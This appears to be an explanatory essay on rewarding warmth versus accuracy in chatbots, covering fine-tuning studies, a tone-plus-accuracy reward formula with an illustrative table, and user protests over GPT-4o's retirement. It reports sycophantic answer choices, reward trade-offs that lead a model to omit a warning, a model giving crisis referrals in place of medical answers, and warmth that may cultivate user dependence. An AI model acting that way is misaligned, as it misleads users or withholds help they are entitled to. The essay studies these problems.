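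Other results from Shi's team suggest that training models to be warm everywhere is worse than training them to be warm where it fits. The team built a smaller training set in which math answers were direct, corrections firm, medical answers professional and emotional support warm, and a comparison version in which every answer was warm. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version lowered the scores of all three models by 9 to 23 points. Fitting the tone to the task gave better scores in every case, and one model improved by 20 points. But on a separate test, all three models trained this way still chose the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. They also usually sounded less empathetic than the uniformly warm models.

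Developers can make the same distinction in a system prompt. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested.

A model can also react too strongly to emotion. When the researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

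Shi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question of reward, a preliminary one in which they trained one model, once, with a reward that mainly scored empathy. The model's empathy rose, but its factual recall and honesty fell. By contrast, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a form of training that made four models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. Warmth and reliability therefore don't have to conflict in every respect, but a developer who rewards warmth without protecting accuracy will probably lose some accuracy.

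### Scoring tone and accuracy separately

The obvious remedy is to score the two qualities separately and combine them:

R = a + w · t

Here a is a score for accuracy (including whether anything important is missing), t is a score for tone, and w is the weight given to tone. Mu's rule-based rewards already combined several scores in this way. Alternatively, the developer can set a minimum for a and use tone to choose among the answers that reach it.

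To see how the choice matters, take the replies about the cat and add a version of the gentle truth without the warning about future cats. Leaving out the warning makes the reply more comforting, because the man might hear it as a reproach. With invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Reply | Accuracy | Comfort | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 0.25 | Comfort, if accuracy is at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
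| False comfort | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.43 | Rejected |
| Blunt truth | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Gentle truth | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.70 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Gentle truth, no warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.13 | Rejected |

False comfort loses under all three rules because the lie reduces accuracy far more than it increases comfort. The small omission is harder to deal with, because at w = 1 the reply without the warning scores 0.10 higher. With that gap and β = 10, a model that wrote both versions equally often before training would leave out the warning 73% of the time afterward. The reply with the warning scores higher only when w is below 0.5. The formula can't determine the right weight, which depends on how much comfort is worth giving up for the warning.

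Setting a minimum accuracy score doesn't avoid this choice, because lowering the minimum from 0.95 to 0.85 would make the reply without the warning win again. The developer still has to decide how serious an omission must be before no amount of comfort can make up for it. A minimum also doesn't reward the model for becoming more accurate once it has passed. The answer to a question such as "Was it my fault?" is partly a moral judgment, and the accuracy score covers only the facts behind that judgment.

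The developer could let users choose w. ChatGPT offers styles such as Friendly and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI (2026). If a higher setting raised w, a user who asked for a friendlier tone could also get less accurate answers without knowing it. Requiring a minimum accuracy at every setting would limit this. Someone still has to choose the default, which many people will never change, and one setting may not suit the same person all day. The woman might want blunt advice about her budget but gentleness about a death in the family.

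The tone score also has to measure the right thing. Shi and colleagues found that people gave very different absolute ratings for empathy but generally agreed on which of two replies showed more, so comparisons are the safer way to collect these labels. The best automatic judge they tested matched people's choices 80% of the time. The metric Ibrahim's team had used to track warmth matched only 31% of the time, although that team also had people confirm that its trained models sounded warmer.

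The combined design is still mostly a proposal. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they tested neither. Shi's team also left a mixed reward to future work.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o were unusually public about how much they valued a pleasing model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o within hours, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The company later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth."

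*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days of that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters cared about rather than what most users thought.

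OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and later models had better personalities and more settings. If the 0.1% counts people on free plans, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among people who could. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. Some business customers kept it inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). The campaign was still running in October, when supporters asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers others would need to run it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the earliest version available to developers was due to close on October 23.

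One reading is that these users know what serves them. They had used the model for months, so their judgment was much better informed than a click after one flattering answer. In Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss*, one woman with ADHD said that an AI companion had helped her with daily routines. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also judged whether the replacement was adequate and the decision reasonable. A developer can answer those arguments, but not by calling them symptoms.

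On the other reading, the attachment is the effect to avoid. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes research on companion chatbots that supports interpreting the protest as grief, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Several lawsuits name GPT-4o in connection with users' deaths. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If a model can make users loyal without helping them, their loyalty is poor evidence that they benefit, even after months of use.

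Posts and petitions cannot show which reading is right, and each may be right about different people. A better test would randomly assign volunteers to use one of two equally accurate models, one warmer and one plainer, for several months, and then compare the two groups' sleep, work and friendships as well as their satisfaction.

### Paternalism and the cost of a less pleasing model

Many protesters objected less to the new model than to having no say. Lai quotes a user who compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away." Users had more reason to complain in September 2025, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The objection is that adults choose indulgent friends and sentimental films without a company's permission, and a developer has no better claim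 to decide how much warmth is good for them.

The usual reply is that a developer has to decide, since some tone must be the default. OpenAI conceded after the April 2025 update that one default cannot suit 500 million people. Consent also has limits. A person who selects a friendly style has agreed to friendliness but not to wrong medical answers, and can't easily tell when a friendly answer is wrong. If a chatbot tells a man that he treated his sister fairly, she may be harmed even though she didn't choose the chatbot's style.

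This reply is a much better argument for protecting accuracy than for withholding warmth. If a warm answer is true and complete, the developer needs some evidence of harm before withholding it from an adult who wants it. The case for intervening is stronger with children and people in crisis, who may be less able to judge how the warmth affects them. OpenAI's stated policy now leans toward letting adults choose, with a version of ChatGPT for adults based on "treating adults like adults" and age prediction to identify younger users.

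A less pleasing model can also cost a company money, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026) quotes a user who canceled a subscription over GPT-4o's retirement and describes a company that has to choose between indulging users and losing them. If only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o, the direct loss was probably small. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, but the model was also new and more capable, so the increase is weak evidence of the value of its tone.

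Competition may matter more than any single model's retirement. People in Cheng's experiments responded well to endorsement, so a company whose model corrects people could lose them to one whose model doesn't. OpenAI says that users' wish for GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Lawsuits push the other way, but they arrive years after the training decision and concern the most extreme cases. A slightly softened answer about a marketing budget is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit and may well help keep a subscriber.
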